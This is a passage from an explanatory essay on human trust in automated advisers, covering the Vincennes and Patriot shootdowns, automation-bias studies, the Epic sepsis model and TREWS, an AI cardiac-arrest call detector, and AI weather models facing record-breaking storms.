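| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Tell headquarters they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
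| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Hold fire on the captain's decision |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Continue radio warnings; soon report a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, still climbing | Fire two missiles |

Captain Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the possible threat, and he spent most of that time directing the fight against the gunboats. He held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. One officer jumped up and told him that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to show that he had heard.

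### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

The mistaken identity probably began with a real signal from another aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to a radio query with a code, and the airliner's sent only the code 6760. But the ship's identification supervisor was using a separate device that picked up replies from a set distance until someone changed the setting by hand. He left it set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the device could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there.

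The supervisor saw code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, although the Aegis tracking computer never attached this code to the airliner. He announced a possible F-14 on the internal circuit, and another crew member labelled the airliner an F-14 on the large screen.

The altitude error is harder to explain. Aegis showed a steady climb, yet the tactical information coordinator, one of the operators, reported that the aircraft was descending. Three others agreed with him, though perhaps not independently. The large screens in front of the commanders could not show altitude, so anyone checking it had to read a text display on a console. The investigators suggested that the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, or called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes. Because the range was steadily decreasing, either mistake would have made the aircraft seem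 to be descending.

Two Navy medical specialists offered another explanation, "scenario fulfillment". Under stress, someone already convinced of what is happening may unconsciously distort new information to fit. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking. He considered the officer in charge of his team weak and inexperienced, and he began to act as its leader, shouting by the end. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed on the coordinator's reports without looking at the readout directly in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

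Like the fire commanders who made recognition-primed decisions, these men acted on a familiar pattern. They missed the signs that the situation did not fit the pattern, which should have made them reconsider.

Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Investigators traced one of these memories to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the aircraft was falling into the sea. The ship's report to headquarters also gave the altitude as 7,800 feet and descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving. The tapes showed that it had not been diving before it was hit, and without them the Navy might have drawn its lessons from a false account.

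Whether an accurate reading would have saved the airliner is less certain. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Crowe doubted that the errors had been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and that a fighter at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

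Most of the other cues could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter. Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and Airbuses normally climbed at 350 to 370, so the aircraft's speed of about 380 knots was weak evidence for either. The aircraft did not answer the warnings, but its pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

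The crew's experience in the Gulf may also have misled them. In the month before the shooting, US ships there issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew could easily have learned from this to expect that any aircraft they challenged would be military. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the region's air traffic control centre at Oman in a single week that July.

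The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged it not to be a threat. Two of his crew identified it as an Iranian passenger flight. They said they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing it. The captain of the Sides had an easier decision, because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not fighting gunboats. Still, the US Department of Defense record shows that another crew could assess the situation correctly at the time.

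### Two Patriot shootings

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of its engineers told him the engineers had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are far more likely.

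The first shooting occurred on the night of March 22, 2003, as a Royal Air Force Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew queried its transponder, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several causes. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough that the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode. The battery's communications equipment was still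 on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the event. With a minute, the crew could have asked the neighbouring battery, but in less than ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject what was on the screen. The British inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

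After this, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. In April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

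The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a simpler account. According to Central Command, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. If Hawley is right, they accepted a false track, and the jet happened to be near where the interceptor was searching for its target. Either way, agreement among three groups of operators did not prevent the error. The officer also misunderstood what his order would do, so it is hard to say that anyone approved the shot.

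Some operators had already begun to doubt the system. A press report reprinted by the AI Incident Database describes a television journalist's time with a Patriot unit whose operators saw false ballistic-missile tracks. They wondered whether the targets were real but had no dependable way to tell.

### What nobody had tested

Patriot's designers and users had been warned about these errors. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed operators would catch the system's mistakes but never tested whether they could. Testers concentrated on hardware and software, and tended to treat poor human performance as a training problem that someone else could fix later.

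Training made matters worse by teaching crews, mostly through repetitive drills, to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised against general types of threat and were not taught to spot false alarms. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' skill at keeping track of friendly and enemy aircraft. Although Patriot crews practised a lot, they therefore got little accurate feedback on the judgment they would need most.

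The war also differed from what Patriot was built for. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's mostly automatic procedure suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the system faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The encrypted transponder system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the air-defence systems did not share information well.

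Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the board counted eight as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But US units fired on only 11 occasions, and two of those shots (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The coalition flew 41,000 flights, so about one in 20,000 was lost this way. Real attacks were so rare that even this low error rate made a large share of the alarms false. An operator who knew only that Patriot almost never hit friendly aircraft would have trusted its recommendations to fire far too much.

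In 2006, Hawley worked on an operational test of improved software. Crews again shot down friendly aircraft in the simulated battles and made many of the same errors. By 2017 the Army had added checks on firing decisions and taught operators how to question a classification, but Hawley still considered their training too short.

### Neither rule would have worked

Neither always trusting the computer nor always trusting people would have prevented both errors. On the Vincennes, the crew's reports were less accurate than the data Aegis recorded, and a captain who trusted Aegis might have spared the airliner. The Patriot crew trusted its computer and shot down the Tornado. A more sceptical officer might have saved the aircraft, but the same scepticism could have let a real missile through.

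The Vincennes crew misread good data from Aegis, but they also accepted a false F-14 code from another device on the ship. The contrast with Patriot, where operators accepted bad data, is therefore only partial. Aegis measured position and height, and Crowe stressed that people still had to identify the type of aircraft. Patriot also classified the objects it detected. A commander therefore has to know whether a screen shows a measurement or a guess about what the measurement means.

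The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably needed only to wait, because the aircraft's next movements would have changed its classification. The captain of the Vincennes did wait while the airliner closed from 20 miles to about 10, but the reports he received in that time got worse. Waiting improves a decision only if better information is likely to arrive, and it is risky when the threat may be real.

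An independent source of information would have been more useful in both cases. USS Sides had a better reading of the airliner, and a wider air picture would probably have helped the Patriot battery identify the Tornado. The Defense Science Board also recommended protected corridors for returning aircraft, which would lower the risk without requiring anyone to judge well in seconds.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

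Hawley attributes much of the Patriot crews' behaviour to automation bias. This bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine has not reported it (an error of omission).

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flight task, in which they steered and watched a set of gauges. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

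These were students with little at stake, so the percentages do not carry over to a missile crew. The comparison with the unaided group is more informative, because it shows that people who could do a task almost perfectly did it much worse when a fairly reliable machine was helping. A later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), found that students made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, whereas Patriot's training had rewarded speed.

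In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on the wrong advice when it happened. The study was small, and participants in a web experiment are under far less pressure than an air-defence crew facing an incoming missile.

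People also ignore good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. The predictions did not improve diagnoses on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own judgment. The radiologists also did not allow for the fact that the predictions were based on much of the same evidence they had. Hawley sees a similar danger in air defence, where operators who distrust the system may intervene too much during a large missile attack and fail to keep up.

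A warning about automation bias can therefore do harm if it only makes people more suspicious. They need to learn when a particular machine tends to be wrong, which requires practice on cases where it fails as well as cases where it works.

### What the Navy changed

After the Vincennes incident, Fogarty recommended that the large screens be able to show altitude and that the identification device follow the aircraft an operator had selected. He also suggested that target drones in live exercises sometimes imitate airliners, so crews would practise holding fire. Crowe wanted the displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

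Kahneman and Klein recount that the disaster also led the Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It brought together psychologists, engineers and serving officers to improve displays and training.

One result was a prototype display, which Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues describe in *Implications of Decision-Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (1998). It plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, so officers could see a climb without having to remember earlier numbers. It also listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing. This was meant to help officers who recognised a pattern quickly to notice evidence that did not fit it.

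The researchers tested the prototype with experienced officers in simulated encounters in crowded coastal waters. They compared how well the officers tracked the important contacts, whether they took the required defensive steps in time and how much they had to ask one another about the situation. With the display, officers took more of the required steps and needed fewer clarifying messages.

TADMUS also produced training in how to question a first assessment. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (1998), by Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson, describes an exercise in which officers imagine that an infallible crystal ball has told them their assessment is wrong, and have to explain how that could be. Trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence than untrained officers and thought of more alternative explanations. The exercise takes time, so the officers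 also learned to ask first whether they could safely delay.

These trials measured behaviour in simulators, where the designers knew what every aircraft was. They could not show how often the display or the training would prevent a mistaken shootdown at sea. The display would have made the airliner's climb obvious to the captain of the Vincennes. It would have helped the Patriot crew less, because the Tornado was in fact descending towards them and its transponder was silent.

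## Two medical alarms: sepsis during COVID-19 and cardiac arrest on the telephone

Hospital staff may receive dozens of alarms in a day, while Patriot crews in Iraq rarely had one to act on. Staff usually have more time to check each alarm, because they can go and look at the patient, but most of the alarms are false. Two medical alarms are unusually well documented. The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients for sepsis, and hospitals across the United States were using it when COVID-19 arrived. A program in Copenhagen analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and researchers tested it there in a randomised trial.

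### The Epic Sepsis Model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also appear in many patients who do not have sepsis.

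Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released its sepsis model in 2018. The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the training data. Epic has kept the formula private, but the inputs come from the patient's record and include antibiotics. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and sends an alert when it reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose six.

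*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan before the pandemic, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. On the main measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the model achieved 0.63. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

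With the threshold at six, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors were already doing, since only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time. Staff therefore had to respond to alerts in about 38 stays to find one such patient.

Epic had reported much better results. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, quotes one of the researchers, who said Epic's analysis was not wrong. The company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients.

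These numbers make alert fatigue likely, in which people who receive too many useless alerts stop paying attention to any of them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Alert fatigue is roughly the opposite of automation bias, and it is harder to call a mistake, because a nurse who ignores an alert from a system that is usually wrong will usually be right to do so.

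### More alerts from fewer patients

When COVID-19 reached US hospitals in early 2020, some were using a sepsis model that Epic had trained before the disease existed. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at hospitals in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case, used an alert threshold of six and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

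| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while sepsis alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day more than doubled. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

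Part of the rise in the share came from cancelled elective surgery rather than the virus itself, because many of the less sick patients were no longer in hospital. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the 6,634 who remained would have produced the same 953 alerts as before, a share of 14%. Cancellations can therefore explain at most a little under half of the rise from 9% to 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or sick in a different way.

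Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right, so none of this proves that the model had become less accurate. They suggest distribution shift as a possible cause but also note that accurate alerts can overwhelm an understaffed hospital. More than a quarter of the patients admitted with COVID-19 in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care, so many of the extra alerts may have identified people in real danger. Kamran and colleagues cite later work in which the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts.

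Both findings can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new disease raised every patient's score by four points, the order would stay the same, but many more patients would reach the threshold of six. A hospital could raise the threshold, although it would first have to work out what had changed.

Even a correct alert could have led to the wrong treatment. Hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around treating bacterial infections with antibiotics, which do not work against a virus. The situation was novel for an adviser because a feverish patient with failing organs might now need different care. The disease was also new to doctors, but they knew a pandemic had begun. The model produced only a score, with no indication that the patients differed from those in its training data.

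The nurses noticed the problem because of the number of alerts, which a hospital can track without knowing which alerts are right. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had reached 15% two weeks after the first case. A daily count might have prompted a review a week or more before Michigan's pause, though it could not have shown whether the model or the patients had changed. The pause was easy to reverse, and judging by the pre-pandemic figures, Michigan probably lost little by it.

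### Credit for what doctors already knew

The Epic model's record had a second problem, which existed before the pandemic. The model could get credit for predicting an illness that a doctor had already recognised. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The antibiotic order raises the patient's score and triggers an alert. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis a few hours later, an evaluation would count the alert as a correct prediction.

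Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for suspected sepsis) as a sign that a doctor was already concerned. In 85% of the 3,766 stays with sepsis, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for it. The researchers then scored the model three times, leaving out more of the later predictions each time.

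| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance in the last row, where a warning would have been most useful. A hospital that saw only the first row would have thought the alarm worked well.

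However, only part of the model's apparent skill came from doctors. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model because the record contains less information. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Only the Epic model's extra decline of 0.06 suggests that it relied on treatment.

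The scoring method may also have made the Epic model look worse than it was. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the period counted. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, which gave them many chances to reach a high score, while patients with sepsis often received treatment within a few hours.

Treatment can distort the recorded outcomes as well as the model's inputs. Researchers often define sepsis using Sepsis-3, which they apply automatically by looking for organ dysfunction together with a culture and repeated doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, it helps create a case that is then counted as a correct prediction. That makes the hospital a wicked environment for the model, as the typhoid ward was for Hogarth's physician. Missed cases can also go uncounted, because a patient whose sepsis nobody treats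 doesn't meet the automated definition.

Patients also tend to meet the Sepsis-3 definition late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. A model that predicts this three hours ahead may therefore still be four hours later than a doctor would want.

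### TREWS and the trials

A different sepsis alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), has done better in use. It was built at Johns Hopkins University with help from nurses and intensive care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on two years of data from five hospitals, covering 469,419 patient visits. TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 38% of the alerts that staff evaluated proved to be sepsis. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of alerts, and for 73% they did so within three hours.

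After feedback from clinicians, one hospital's version sent an alert only once there was a sign of organ dysfunction. This made the alerts more reliable but gave clinicians somewhat less warning time. The change was probably worthwhile, because an early alert doesn't help if nobody reads it.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* summarises a larger study of TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient visits. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. However, the study did not randomly assign patients to fast or slow responses. Clinicians may respond faster on a quiet ward or to a patient with obvious symptoms, and those patients might have done better even without an alert.

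Randomised evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies, only three of which examined care after an alert. One was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients, rather than individuals, to an alert system or ordinary care. Among patients with sepsis, 68% received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alerts, compared with about 60% without them. Faster treatment is encouraging, but it doesn't show that fewer patients died. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies that recorded deaths and found that alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death, though other improvements made at the same time could account for some of the difference.

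### The current Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and a hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had adopted the new version. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. More importantly, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. In the cases it caught, it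 was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the health system.

These hospitals were already acting on the alerts, so the alerts could have contaminated the outcomes in the way described above. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was no more common than before the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running the model silently for 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. No clinician saw the scores, so they could not affect treatment. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first culture or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first lactate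 test. The new version seems to give real early warning, although some of its measured accuracy still comes from predictions made after doctors have begun to suspect sepsis.

The alert burden remains heavy. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospitals in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual statistics hide this. Using the highest score from each hospital stay gave an AUROC of 0.86, but scoring every prediction separately gave only 0.62. A nurse who gets an alert has to judge that one prediction without knowing whether it will be the patient's highest.

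The meaning of a score also varies between health systems. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and between 29 and 37 at the other three, so a score of 20 would trigger an alert only at Michigan. A nurse who moved to another system would have to relearn how seriously to take a given score.

All the patients in these two large studies came to hospital between 2023 and 2025, and none of the results shows how the new version would handle another unfamiliar disease. Adjusting a model to a hospital's past patients improves its performance on similar ones, but the past data contain no cases of a new disease. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem more directly with a model called COMPOSER, which checks whether a patient's data resemble what it has seen before. If they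 do not, it marks the case as indeterminate instead of giving a score. Abstaining in this way would reduce false alarms, but in a pandemic it might also leave doctors without a score for many of the patients filling the wards.

### Cardiac arrest on the telephone

When someone's heart stops outside a hospital, the emergency dispatcher can tell the caller to begin chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. To do that, the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from a frightened caller's description. Dispatchers in Copenhagen, most of them nurses and the rest paramedics, recognised 77.5% of arrests.

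*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a program that researchers built to help dispatchers. The program transcribes the call and passes the text to a classifier, which estimates the probability of a cardiac arrest and updates the estimate every second. If the estimate passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen without any explanation.

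*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. In 5,242 calls where it suspected an arrest, the system randomly showed or hid the alert. The researchers then used the national cardiac arrest registry to confirm which patients had suffered an arrest, and excluded certain calls, such as those where someone had begun resuscitation before calling. This left 318 arrests with a visible alert and 336 with a hidden one.

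Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they could see the alert and 90.5% when they could not. They gave instructions for resuscitation in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% with a hidden one. Neither difference was statistically significant. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups.

Yet the program was better than the dispatchers at finding arrests. Across all 169,049 calls that it processed, it caught 85.0% of the confirmed arrests. It also raised many more false alarms, and only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions. As with Patriot, the share of false alarms is high largely because real cases are rare. In 100,000 calls there are about 660 arrests, and the program flags about 560 of them. It wrongly flags only 2.6% of the other calls, but that comes to nearly 2,600, or more than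 four false alerts for every true one.

### Why better recognition made so little difference

The trial left dispatchers little room to improve. It could include only arrests that the program had flagged, and dispatchers without help already recognised 90.5% of those. Even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, recognition would have risen by only 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, and they included fewer calls than planned. The result is compatible with no benefit or a modest one.

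Dispatchers recognised more than 90% of the arrests in the trial but only 77.5% of arrests overall, so they probably did much worse on the ones that the program missed. The dispatchers and the program both depended on what the caller said. A caller who described a dying person's gasps as breathing, for example, could mislead both. An adviser with the same evidence as the person it advises tends to be least helpful in the hardest cases.

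The dispatchers also did not act on the alerts quickly. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert appeared and 22 seconds after a hidden one would have. They may have ignored the alert or kept questioning the caller until they were sure. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have given the dispatchers more training on the program. But dispatchers who had learned that most alerts were false had a good reason to keep questioning callers.

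Whether the dispatchers should have obeyed the alerts depends on the burden of false alarms. If they had obeyed every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but they would also have sent a full emergency response to 1,519 more calls where there was no arrest, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. This would have raised the number of such ambulance trips in the city by 2.7%. A city might accept that increase if it had ambulances to spare, but perhaps not if urgent calls were already waiting. Under the protocol, any dispatcher who accepted an alert had to send an ambulance and a doctor at once. A less demanding rule would be to ask the caller again whether the patient is breathing normally, but the trial did not test that.

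Later research has not settled the matter. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* (2024) described commercial systems that analyse emergency calls as still investigational. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found only two randomised trials, one on recognising patients' conditions and one on dispatch decisions. Together, the trials showed no consistent improvement. None of the 11 studies that developed a new model tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

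### Two environments and the time to check

The telephone program works in the more valid environment. A cardiac arrest is a definite event, and a caller at the patient's side can usually report the main signs, unresponsiveness and absent or abnormal breathing. Sepsis has no clear boundary. When Dutta and colleagues applied three accepted definitions to the same patients, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC of the same scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

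The telephone program also gets better feedback, because an ambulance crew reaches the patient soon after the call and the registry records what was wrong. An alert to a dispatcher cannot cause a cardiac arrest, whereas a sepsis alert can lead to the orders that later count as evidence of sepsis. These advantages probably help explain why the telephone program performed as well on live calls as on old recordings, where it had caught 84.1% of arrests. By contrast, the first Epic model fell far short of its developer's figures as soon as outsiders tested it.

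The time available to check an alert matters less than how long a useful check takes. Sepsis develops over hours, but examining a patient and waiting for blood tests takes up a good part of that time, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to Dutta and colleagues. Staff must also divide their time among all the patients with alerts, and in April 2020 they had little to spare. A dispatcher has only seconds but is already talking to the one person who can answer the question.

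Only the sepsis model has a record from the start of a new disease. The Copenhagen trial ended on December 31, 2019, so it did not test the program on calls made during the pandemic, when many more people were short of breath and some callers may have been afraid to go near the patient. Because the classifier relied on the caller's words, these changes could have made it less accurate. However, a dispatcher who recognised the arrest would still have known what to do, because the need for chest compressions had not changed.

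## Weather models facing record-breaking events

Weather forecasting meets both conditions for trustworthy judgment better than sepsis prediction does. Today's winds, pressure and humidity strongly constrain tomorrow's weather, so the environment is highly valid, and forecasters can check every forecast within days. Acting on their advice also doesn't distort the record, because evacuating a coast doesn't change the hurricane's path. AI models trained on decades of weather data now beat physics-based models on most routine measures. But the most dangerous storms and heatwaves are rare, and the worst may exceed anything in the training data.

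### Two ways to forecast the weather

An AI weather model learns how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. FourCastNet, an early example, takes in global values of 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, and predicts them six hours ahead. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with what happened and adjusts the model to reduce the error. To forecast five days ahead, the model runs 20 times, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. Most AI weather models learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

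A physics-based model calculates the next state of the atmosphere from equations for motion, heat and moisture. These equations still apply to a storm stronger than any on record, so the model can in principle produce one. It can still be badly wrong, because it has to approximate clouds and other processes too small for its grid, and because it starts from incomplete observations. An AI model uses patterns learned from its training data instead of solving those equations, so its accuracy beyond that data depends on whether patterns from milder weather still hold.

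### Taking the strongest storms away

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower, so they deleted the moments between 1979 and 2015 when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all storms in Categories 3 to 5 of the five-step hurricane scale. They then trained the model from scratch on the remaining data five times, with different random starting values each time.

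Removing the strong storms cut the training data by a quarter, which could have weakened the model by itself. The researchers therefore trained a control version on a dataset of the same size that kept every strong storm and left out randomly chosen ordinary moments instead.

Both versions of the model forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a single day. The control version predicted this increase about a day late, but almost all of its 255 forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee first weakened and then recovered slowly, never coming close to Category 5. The other storms showed the same pattern. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the reduced training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

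As with P-Flash in the closed bedrooms, nothing in the output showed that the forecast was unreliable. A forecaster would have seen a plausible Category 3 storm. Routine scores didn't reveal the problem either, because both versions did about equally well on global weather, cyclone paths and weaker storms.

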